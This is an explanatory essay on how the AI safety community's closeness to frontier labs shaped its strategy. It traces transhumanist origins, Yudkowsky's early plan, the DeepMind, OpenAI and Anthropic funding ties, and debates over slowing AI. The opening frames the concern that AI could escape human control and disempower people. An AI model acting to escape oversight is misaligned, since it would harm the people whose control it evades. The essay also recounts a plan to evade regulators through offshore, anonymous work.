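# How closeness to frontier AI has shaped the AI safety community's strategy

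## Where the AI safety community came from

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI safety community is a loose network within that field of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who worry mainly that AI systems could surpass human abilities, escape human control and kill or permanently disempower most people. The community has long had ties to the AI industry. Some members founded, funded or joined frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others depend on those companies for access to models. "Closeness" here means any of these ties, whether through people, money or access.

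Many in the community have followed an inside strategy, which means trying to reduce risk by working in the laboratories, advising them or staying on good terms with them. Before 2023 few took up slowdown advocacy, meaning public or political work to slow, pause or halt the development of more capable AI. Critics blame closeness for this, along with an older loyalty to technology. Their charge contains three claims:

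1. Many early AI safety people came from circles that wanted advanced AI built.
2. Closeness to the frontier changed the community's strategy.
3. Identity pressure still discourages slowdown advocacy.

Identity pressure is the social penalty or personal discomfort of holding a position that conflicts with a person's or group's self-image. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) that early safety people could not stand being called Luddites, because being futurists "was their whole identity". She may be right, but that would not show that identity pressure shaped the community's strategy. Former futurists can stop caring about the label, and people who were never futurists can still adapt their plans to suit the companies that pay them. Claims about the community's futurist origins, the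 effect of identity pressure and the influence of AI companies therefore each need their own evidence.

"Shaped" also needs a definition, because it is much easier to show that people in AI safety knew people at the laboratories than to show that these ties affected their strategy. Closeness shaped the community's strategy if its members would have chosen differently with other ties but the same arguments and evidence. If a researcher with no friends at any laboratory reads the same papers as her well-connected colleagues and settles on the same plan, that is some reason to think the friendships did not produce the plan. This test is hard to apply because ties also affect which arguments people hear, and how often, so nobody can vary the ties while holding the arguments perfectly fixed. The early history offers a partial substitute, because one of the field's founders left a dated record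 of what he wanted, what he believed and when each changed.

### Extropians and the singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces it to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment and quotes the Marquis de Condorcet speculating about how far medicine might extend the human life span. In the 1990s, much transhumanist debate took place on the Extropy Institute's mailing list. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, by the institute's president, Max More (1998), defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. *Timeline of the AGI Movement* (Buddhism and AI Initiative, 2026) lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the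 nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Bostrom and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky among the list's subscribers.

The idea that most gripped Yudkowsky was the singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast to foresee. Its best-known early statement came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, who argued in 1993 that creating superhuman AI would end the human era (introduction to Vinge 1993, in *What is the Singularity?*). In his essay *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians list, recalled in a 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky (*Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*) that he first came across the idea in a Vinge novel whose characters come out of stasis to find the Earth empty of people. Many readers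 found the prospect thrilling even though these early accounts made the danger clear.

In November 1996 Yudkowsky told the list about his new web page, in a message headed *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The page gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. In a later passage, which the Buddhism and AI Initiative reproduces, he wrote that he felt his whole ethical system rearrange itself in about five seconds when he first encountered Vinge's idea.

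For some members, these ideas were closer to a creed than a forecast. In October 2000 Elaine Walker told the list that she had made an older version of More's principles part of her life for several years, and that they were easy to remember and to chant. Yudkowsky replied in the thread *v2.5 vs v3.0* (2000) by recommending a creed of his own, *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which he had written for people working to bring the singularity about. Walker is one person and her remark can't represent the whole list, but it is direct evidence that transhumanism was part of some members' identity.

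The circle was never uniform, though. In a 1999 exchange, *Present dangers to transhumanism*, Yudkowsky told other subscribers that a fairly large share of them were "naive technophiles" who thought they could take controlled sips from a tidal wave. When Finney pointed out that many of them did not accept the runaway-AI scenario, Yudkowsky answered that he mostly had in mind people who expected nanotechnology to behave like Santa Claus. Even in this group, people could want a high-technology future without expecting superintelligence, and someone could want that future for decades without ever working on AI.

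Yudkowsky started his own mailing list for people who held both views. He named it SL4, for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much futurism a person could take calmly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took part.

### A plan to build the machine

On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky announced to the Extropians that he had worked out how to reach the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed creating a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the abilities it gains each time, until it passes human level. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

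Yudkowsky's stated reason for hurrying was the threat of nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if people created it first. His reasoning resembles the race argument, the claim that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will take the lead, except that the rival was another technology.

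Most of the document concerns how to get AI built quickly. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture. Businesses would adopt it because it made software cheaper to develop, and their profits would attract more programmers and computing power. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for a prototype and eventually for the seed AI itself. Yudkowsky hoped most of the money would come from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also worried that demand for faster computers might weaken, and wanted software that used enormous amounts of processing power so that chipmakers would keep building factories. Nearly all of this would now be called capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, or promotion of that research.

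He also wrote that the easiest path to the singularity needed "no interference from politicians", with the technophobes busy worrying about something else. If governments did try to regulate AI, his side should fight the rules, and evade them if they passed. He suggested keeping copies of all materials in several offshore locations, moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China, and being ready to switch to anonymous, encrypted collaboration. He hoped this readiness to move would deter legislators from banning the work, if they understood that a ban would only send it overseas.

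The idea of stopping was already public, so all this can't be excused on the ground that nobody had thought of it. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, arguing that humanity should give up some lines of research as too dangerous. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence three months later, on 27 July. From 2000 to 2006 the institute gave its main purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By then Yudkowsky had dropped the idea of an AI industry as probably unnecessary, because he now thought a small private team could write the seed AI directly.

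"Friendly" was a fairly recent addition to Yudkowsky's thinking. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts an argument he held in 1997 that made safety engineering look unnecessary. He reasoned that life either has a meaning or does not. If it does not, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect which action has the highest expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). People should therefore act as though life has a meaning, and since humans have failed to discover what it is, they should build a superintelligence that can. His answer to the objection that the machine might exterminate humanity was that either extermination is the right thing to do, or nothing is right and the objection has no force.

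Yudkowsky later identified two of the errors. The cancelling trick works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so it shows nothing special about a meaningless universe. Worse, he had assumed that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would necessarily do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence can understand human morality perfectly and ignore it.

Yudkowsky let go of the assumption slowly. According to a summary of his post *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he first considered Friendly AI as a contingency plan, and having a fallback allowed him to start reconsidering his views on morality. By June 2001, Friendly AI had become a research subject. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether the first human-equivalent or superhuman mind would act benevolently, and set out design features meant to ensure that it would. He treated the question of whether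 to build such a mind as settled.

### What changed his mind, and what didn't

In a series of posts in 2008, Yudkowsky tried to explain how he could have been so wrong. These posts are the best first-person evidence of identity pressure in the early period. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how, at nine, he read *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technological optimism by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. He grew up seeing scientists and engineers as the good side, opposed by the kind of people who had once fought vaccination and steam engines. He especially despised those who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, and suspected them of seeking applause or wanting to regulate everything to death. This made it harder for him to change course later, because supporting anything less than full speed ahead felt like joining them.

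In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He told himself that he must have missed it because he was attached to the benefits he expected. But he kept his plan. He wrote that AI still had to come as fast as possible, "but now, with a different reason".

This comes close to the counterfactual test. A very important belief changed, but the strategy that supposedly rested on such beliefs did not. A new argument can honestly support an old plan. If nanotechnology really was about to become lethal and only a superhuman mind could contain it, then haste was right whatever Yudkowsky had wanted beforehand. His memory may also be unreliable, since he was writing a decade later, for readers he wanted to teach about self-deception, and he admitted that he could not bear to reread his early work. But the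 dated documents are consistent with his order of events. The slogan about getting to the singularity as fast as possible is from 1996, before he had noticed any threat to the species. By 2000 the threat from nanotechnology was his main argument for speed.

The real break came in late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) says that Yudkowsky looked again at his 1997 designs and saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. He concluded that he had spent six years avoiding this discovery, and that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. Saying so hurt his standing among people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all mental tasks. They respected those who had a program, or at least a start-up that would write one once funded, and had no recognised place for someone who first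 wanted to work out what he didn't know. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who commented on the post, thought this was exaggerated, because plenty of academics did what Yudkowsky described and called it theoretical AI research. Goertzel has a point, which suggests that the penalty came more from one small group and its values than from the field at large.

Yudkowsky only partly blamed the loss of status. He thought the deeper problem was that he had never believed the future could actually be lost. Once he did believe it, in his words, "my childhood technophilia finally broke".

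He changed his mind while moving in much the same circles, and he credits the change to a technical insight about optimisation. This counts against any strong claim that identity prevents people in such a scene from following an argument to an unwelcome conclusion. By his own account, though, identity delayed that change by about six years.

Yudkowsky resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He meant this as a rule for people building AI, above all himself, and did not go on to campaign for laws to stop the others. In 2008 he still thought his younger self had been mostly right about regulators. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful medicines. He also still intended to build AGI. When a commenter treated Friendliness as a separate task to complete before starting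 on AGI, he replied that Friendly AI research was AGI research with the unstable designs ruled out.

The commenter was Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, and the exchange is an early example of a dispute that has continued ever since. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably not be the first to build AGI, and its work would then be unlikely to affect humanity's future. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there is no point in getting there sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good. Yudkowsky suspected that AGI researchers found the prospect of a rival's headline frightening and real, but the prospect of killing everyone by mistake not quite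 real. Carl Shulman commented that cutting back on precautions because a rival is even more reckless is "not wrong, arms races are nasty", but that people go astray when they apply the reasoning in a biased way.

### From Friendly AI to alignment theory

Yudkowsky now says on his website that everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier is "completely obsolete". He replaced it with a mathematical programme. He argued that a mind able to rewrite itself precisely will tend to keep its original goals, because changing them would look like a mistake when judged by those goals. The goals of the first mind to reach that stage might therefore determine the future permanently. He wanted a formal theory of how such a mind could modify itself, including the parts that do the modifying, without losing its goals. Researchers later gave the name "alignment" to the wider problem of making an AI system pursue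 the aims its makers or humanity intend.

The people who worked on this theory came to it largely through a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there on reasoning and self-deception became the basis for the site LessWrong, and the community that grew up around his writing and the site are known as rationalists. Those posts include the ones about his own folly, so the rationalists' early canon contained a long warning about technophile identity from someone who had suffered from it. Newcomers after 2008 could read the warning before making the same mistake, though it may not have protected them.

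The Singularity Institute changed its stated mission in 2007, and the *Timeline of AI safety* describes a drift over these years from creating friendly AI towards reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. In 2013 the institute sold the "Singularity" name to Singularity University and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The *Timeline* dates the field's separation from transhumanism to the same year.

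This way of thinking continued after the name changed. In October 2013 MIRI's staff discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky's premise that civilisation was not handling AI friendliness and probably wouldn't, and the conclusion that followed, "our mission: just go do it". The plan was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, find money for them and hold research workshops. Yudkowsky took civilisation's failure as fixed and planned around it, though someone equally pessimistic might have tried to persuade governments or the public to do better. MIRI did not call for a halt to frontier development until roughly a decade later.

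### Other ways in

Yudkowsky left far more text than anyone else, but several early contributors took different paths, which did not depend on the Extropians. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 about the moral consequences of machines that pursue aims their makers specified badly, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later cited him for stating the problem clearly. I. J. Good, a statistician, described an "intelligence explosion" in the mid-1960s. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of general AI at length in *Catastrophe* (2004), and MIRI researchers judged in 2013 that he had apparently come to the subject independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

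Other cases are mixed. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other to make the subject respectable. He also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, so he had ties to both academia and transhumanism. According to the note on contributors in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson held a post in economics at George Mason University and was affiliated with Bostrom's institute. The book collects his long disagreement with Yudkowsky over how suddenly a self-improving AI might take off.

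The largest group of newcomers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and later became a main source of money and staff for AI safety. Its ties to the field strengthened from 2013. Many of its members, like Karnofsky, had started with global poverty and health and came to AI by comparing causes. Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, also came in through effective altruism. She told Shapira that AI danger was never her identity, but that it had always been deeply important to the LessWrong people.

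Nobody seems to have counted early members by background, so "many" in the claim about origins rests on names and documents. The claim looks secure for the founders. The first organisation grew directly out of transhumanist mailing lists, and the *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had both made fortunes in technology, as key funders up to 2012. This is close to the funding model Yudkowsky had sketched in 2000. The proportion in the wider community of 2014 is a guess, and it was probably falling as effective altruists joined. Their arrival also makes later strategy hard to explain by futurist identity alone. Those who came to AI from global health causes such as malaria nets had no childhood technophilia to protect, yet many of them also chose to work on alignment and left slowing AI to others.

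## How people worried about AI came to found and fund the leading laboratories

Others with the same worries built AI themselves, or paid people who did. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that safety people had not only failed to fight the AI companies, but "they keep creating them and leading investment in them". This is much truer of some companies than of others. The community introduced DeepMind to its first big investor. It gave OpenAI a large grant more than a year after the company opened. Anthropic's founders and lead investors were mostly people close to the community.

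### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg was the link to the safety community, through Yudkowsky's SL4 list and his 2008 argument with Yudkowsky about Friendliness. He also had a background in academic AI research. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), his doctoral thesis under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, explored AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which no computer could run in full. An AIXI agent considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

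Hassabis also talked about risk. Alexander quotes him as saying that, as superintelligence got closer, it might be best to pause work on performance and have the world's best mathematicians help analyse the systems in minute detail. In what he called speculation, Alexander also suggested that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could take their time checking their work because nobody else would be close. If he was right, the founders accepted much of the race argument and planned to prevent a race by getting far ahead.

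DeepMind struggled to raise money, as Hassabis later said himself. In Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an angel investor defends those who refused, noting that the company had no product and no revenue. Peter Thiel, one of the Singularity Institute's funders, agreed to invest. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, Hassabis met him at the Singularity Summit, the annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. Business Insider, relaying The New York Times, adds that Hassabis spent a year preparing what he would say to Thiel at a party. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, a figure that comes from newspaper reports rather than company records.

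In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) goes further, writing that DeepMind "relied on the Rationalists for its early funding" and calling Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and major safety donor, a critical early investor. Tallinn has said that he took no part in the first funding round. His fund joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Thiel was a venture capitalist who made risky investments like this for a living, so it is a stretch to call his investment rationalist money.

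The introduction may still have mattered a great deal, because a company that most investors have turned down can't easily replace the one who said yes. But DeepMind needed this kind of help only briefly. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, bought it in January 2014, as Edge's *Demis Hassabis* confirms.

### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

OpenAI opened in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever among its founders. In their launch statement, which Alexander quotes, they wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do. Landau-Taylor traces the founding to Yudkowsky's arguments and, more immediately, to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety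 there, and months later they helped start OpenAI.

This sequence suggests influence, but Sutskever was already a leading researcher in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and would surely have worked on powerful AI somewhere. Alexander found the founders' reasoning hard to reconstruct. He wrote that they could not claim to be avoiding a race, since creating OpenAI had probably started one against DeepMind. His best guess was that Altman feared the rich would take all the gains from AI and thought a nonprofit would make that less likely.

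The safety community first helped fund a leading laboratory in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the main grant-maker in effective altruism, recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists the same sum. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work.

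Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that staff expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI and only some from the money. They wanted to be closely involved with a company that was openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution), was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fit these criteria best. Staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

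The sizes of the grants reflected that reasoning. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records an October 2017 grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, one-eighth of what OpenAI received over the same length of time.

Open Philanthropy's staff had disagreed with the early emphasis of OpenAI's founders on distributing AI as widely as possible, because they thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 they knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though they expected some in future. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. These priorities did not include slowing down, and Open Philanthropy broadly expected continued AI progress to be good for society.

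Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI when it made the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. It didn't name those advisers, so Amodei and Christiano may have helped assess their own employer.

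These ties probably help explain why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI, but they explain less well why it backed a frontier laboratory at all. Staff counted the existing informal relationships, and the fact that both organisations were in San Francisco, as advantages because they would help the two sides communicate. OpenAI had also made the first approach, asking about money for safety research, and DeepMind already belonged to Google and had little use for a grant. But Open Philanthropy's arguments supported working with some frontier laboratory, and applied to DeepMind about as well as to OpenAI. A funder without these ties could have made the same decision to back one if it accepted the same premises about influence.

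Similar ties in later grants are harder to trace. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organisation generally stopped publishing disclosures of such ties in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

The board seat's effect is also unclear. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". When pressed on this years later, Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had spoken up for safety and governance and encouraged the leadership to spend time on them. He added that influence on a board is hard to prove and that legal limits might prevent anyone from saying more. The case for the grant depended entirely on influence, and this is little public evidence of it. Karnofsky eventually left the board over the conflict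 of interest that Anthropic created. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his seat and later joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

OpenAI is still connected to the 2017 household through Christiano. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, appointed him to its board and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

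### Anthropic

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who had been its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). According to Alexander, the founders billed the new company as even more safety-conscious than OpenAI.

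Safety donors were central to Anthropic's early funding. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million on 28 May. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the technology executive James McClave and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million second round in 2022. Landau-Taylor ranks him as effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud.

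Anthropic published only the total for that second round and the investors' names, but accounts of it often claim more. Landau-Taylor puts FTX's investment at $500 million, and Alexander wrote that most of the round came from rationalists and effective altruists. Both claims are plausible, since the investors included Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who were close colleagues of Bankman-Fried, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. By then, three of the largest donors to AI safety had put money into the same frontier laboratory.

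Many supporters believed that Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier forward, but the company did not promise this in its first announcement. Dario Amodei said he wanted research advances that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, though he expected to focus on research at first. Anthropic made a more cautious statement in March 2023, writing that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

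A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat its peers on most common benchmarks. The 2023 statement described a preference and a current practice, so on that evidence the release broke no promise. But it disappointed supporters who had expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind its rivals. In 2026 the company also weakened its commitment to pause development.

Before Claude's release, an anonymous writer pleaded with Anthropic to hold it back in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, then deleted most of the text after criticism. One commenter assumed that Anthropic's staff were already considering such concerns. Another thought a more detailed post would be useful, because many newer people in AI safety felt positive about Anthropic by default, given its association with effective altruism. If so, Anthropic already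 had trust that a company with the same plan but no such association would have had to earn.

### Whether Anthropic's founders sped up AI

A more serious charge concerns what these people did at OpenAI. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic listed GPT-3 and the scaling laws among its team's earlier work. GPT-3, released in 2020, was a language model far larger than its predecessors. The scaling laws are regularities that developers can use to predict how much a model will improve as they increase its size, training data and computing power. These predictions made it less risky to spend millions on a bigger model.

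Critics within the community say that Dario Amodei and his collaborators acted as moderate accelerationists. They scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, published scaling laws that other labs could use to follow them, and later competed on capabilities at Anthropic. These critics think a product like ChatGPT might not have appeared without them, at least not by 2022.

The same list included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Learning from Human Preferences*, which were safety research. The second describes a method in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly as a step towards alignment, and Christiano did foundational work on it. The method also turned out to make raw language models much more pleasant to use, which helped companies sell them. This complicates the charge, because someone who had worked only on alignment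 at OpenAI could still have sped up the commercial race.

Defenders of the founders concede a lot to the critics. One, arguing with critics online, agreed that releasing GPT-3 clearly brought advanced AI closer and had no direct safety benefit. He still thought the founders had done good, because companies that care about the risk were now in the lead. He also argued that early scaling makes the later transition more gradual, because computer chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains large language models. If everyone had waited, the first company to try would have had much more computing power and could have raced through several generations of models. Starting early spread those generations over years, which gave researchers time to study the weaker ones.

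A critic replied that chips had not improved independently of early scaling, because the boom after ChatGPT drew huge investment into hardware and brought better chips sooner. The defender accepted that AI chips were further along as a result but still thought his argument held. Neither had a model that could determine how much of the extra time was lost.

This rests on a disagreement about how alignment will be solved, if it is. Researchers who expect to learn mainly by experimenting on real systems benefit from a long run of intermediate models, even if advanced AI arrives sooner. Those who think the field needs a theory first are hurt by every lost year and barely helped by a smoother path. On this second view, which resembles MIRI's, the GPT-3 work looks close to indefensible. The work may have been right on the first view, but that doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI did it for this reason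 in 2020, since someone else constructed the defence later.

### Whether the warnings created the race

Landau-Taylor accuses the whole safety community of inspiring OpenAI and the other laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful. An entrepreneur who accepts that belief will conclude that whoever builds such an AI may control the future, and if he also thinks himself more careful than his rivals, he has a reason to hurry. Landau-Taylor adds that leaders of the laboratories spoke and recruited at effective altruism's conferences from 2015, with the movement's full backing, and that this became contentious only around 2022.

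*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes conversations its author had in 2013 with two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI. He recalls asking why their campaign would not simply inspire people to build the thing they feared. By his account, both already knew the objection and called it entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits outweighed the risk or seemed especially interested in the question. He wrote in the essay's LessWrong discussion that he had been a member of the community from 2012 to about 2016 and had done a lot of organising. This is one man's memory from twelve years earlier, in an essay attacking the people he spoke to. If it is accurate, the leaders ran a serious risk of starting a race without having thought much about whether it was worth it.

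Deep learning would arguably have attracted commercial investment without any warnings about superintelligence. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within about a year Google and Facebook had hired some of the field's best-known researchers. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models. When Alexander surveyed the field in 2022, he named Facebook and Salesforce as the companies just behind the leaders, and neither had grown out of the safety community.

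This reply works well against the claim that safety people created the AI industry, but less well against claims about timing or about companies whose explicit goal is AGI. DeepMind began two years before the Toronto result, when ordinary investors were unwilling to fund it. Distrust of existing laboratories then led people to start new ones. OpenAI's founders set up a rival to DeepMind, and some of OpenAI's safety-minded staff later set up a rival to OpenAI. A purely commercial industry would also have had competing firms, but probably not these ones so early, or with so many able researchers who had joined because they thought AI might end the world.

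The grant to OpenAI is the easiest part of the charge to test. Moskovitz thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started up without the $30 million, which is fair, since it was already running. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have either raised money before 2019 and created its for-profit arm sooner, or received more from its original backers, who had pledged up to $1 billion. He also hoped that taking part had slowed things down.

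An opponent of the $30 million grant to OpenAI compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each ball has a small chance of being the model that impresses the next big investor. More money buys more draws. Moskovitz thought this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another company that did only AI research for years, and had seen it raise money on an exciting story and smaller milestones. The opponent conceded that the grant would have little effect if OpenAI could draw on much more money. It is uncertain how much OpenAI could draw on, because its backers had only pledged "up to" $1 billion, but $30 million over three years probably sped it up only a little. Vicarious is weak evidence on the wider question of how AI companies fared without safety donors, because Moskovitz was on its board.

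Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have helped OpenAI more than its money did. Critics of the deal argue that it made OpenAI a respectable employer for effective altruists and gave an influential group a reason not to denounce the lab. Nobody has measured these effects, and the same researchers might have joined anyway because the work was exciting and well paid. The case that safety donors made a difference is stronger for Anthropic, where they led the first two funding rounds. But a team that had built GPT-3 would probably have found other investors in 2021, perhaps on terms that pushed it to develop products sooner.

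The community probably brought forward the race to AGI and added competitors to it, but did not cause it. No one knows how much sooner the race began as a result. Landau-Taylor sees no reason to think AGI is near, so he presents the acceleration as a failure by the community's own standards rather than as a disaster.

He expects the mistake to happen again with governments. He argues that if campaigners persuade Washington that AI is supremely powerful, the military will develop it. Replies on LessWrong showed that this fear had already guided the community's strategy. One commenter wrote that "we" had mostly stayed away from government until two or three years before because of concern about military uses. Another said this was the belief he most wished the community had not held ten years earlier. He thought soldiers and officials were more used to thinking about adversaries than people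 in Silicon Valley were, and less attracted to the idea of machines replacing people.

This is evidence that early safety people held back from asking governments to slow AI down because of a strategic worry, and not only out of loyalty to technology. But they applied the worry unevenly. They thought the message was too dangerous to take to officials, who might have restricted AI, even though they had already taken it to technology founders and investors they knew, who could build it.

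## The view that identity and friendship kept slowing AI off the agenda

Fear of starting a military race may explain why early safety people kept away from governments, but not why so few of them discussed slowing AI even with each other. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, tried to explain this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had long dismissed or ignored attempts to slow it, although the idea of not actively speeding it up was popular.

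### A double standard

She condensed years of conversation into a short comic dialogue. In it, some people want to prevent a catastrophe by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. When others call this extremely ambitious, the first group replies that it is very important and that they are extremely smart. After fifteen years they give up. The others then ask whether someone should try to stop the dangerous AI. The first group answers that this would mean coordinating numerous people, and they aren't delusional.

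Grace tentatively thought people should try to slow AI research, though she could see herself going either way. It bothered her that a single obstacle was enough to end a conversation about slowing down, when alignment researchers put enormous effort into overcoming enormous obstacles. If people had taken the same attitude to technical work, she wrote, there would be no AI safety community, because Yudkowsky would have noticed the difficulties in 2005 and given up.

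This complaint can be fair even if slowing AI is a bad idea. Someone who has compared alignment with global coordination, and concluded that the first is very hard but the second is hopeless, has good reason to work on alignment. Grace claims that the people around her had mostly not made this comparison.

She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the overall speed of AI progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until researchers were confident that the work was safe. She accepted that people had thought seriously about parts of this under other names, such as "differential progress", and about slowing down at some later stage. But she had not seen people consider actively slowing AI now, or be willing to call it that without wincing. She also warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that things might be different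 in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley.

She drew on a small but well-placed circle. The 28 people she thanks by name for discussions include the donor Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. But she didn't count anything, and her essay is one insider's account of what her friends and colleagues tended to say.

### Motives that people would not endorse

Many of the reasons people gave Grace were serious arguments, including the race argument. She suspected that other motives were also at work, ones that people would be less willing to defend. Some had come up at least once in conversation, and others only seemed to her to be going on:

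- **Seeming a Luddite.** People who deeply appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to be even superficially on the side of its opponents.
- **Love of the puzzle.** Understanding minds well enough to build new ones out of mathematics is a fascinating project, and it is hard to feel that one shouldn't take part.
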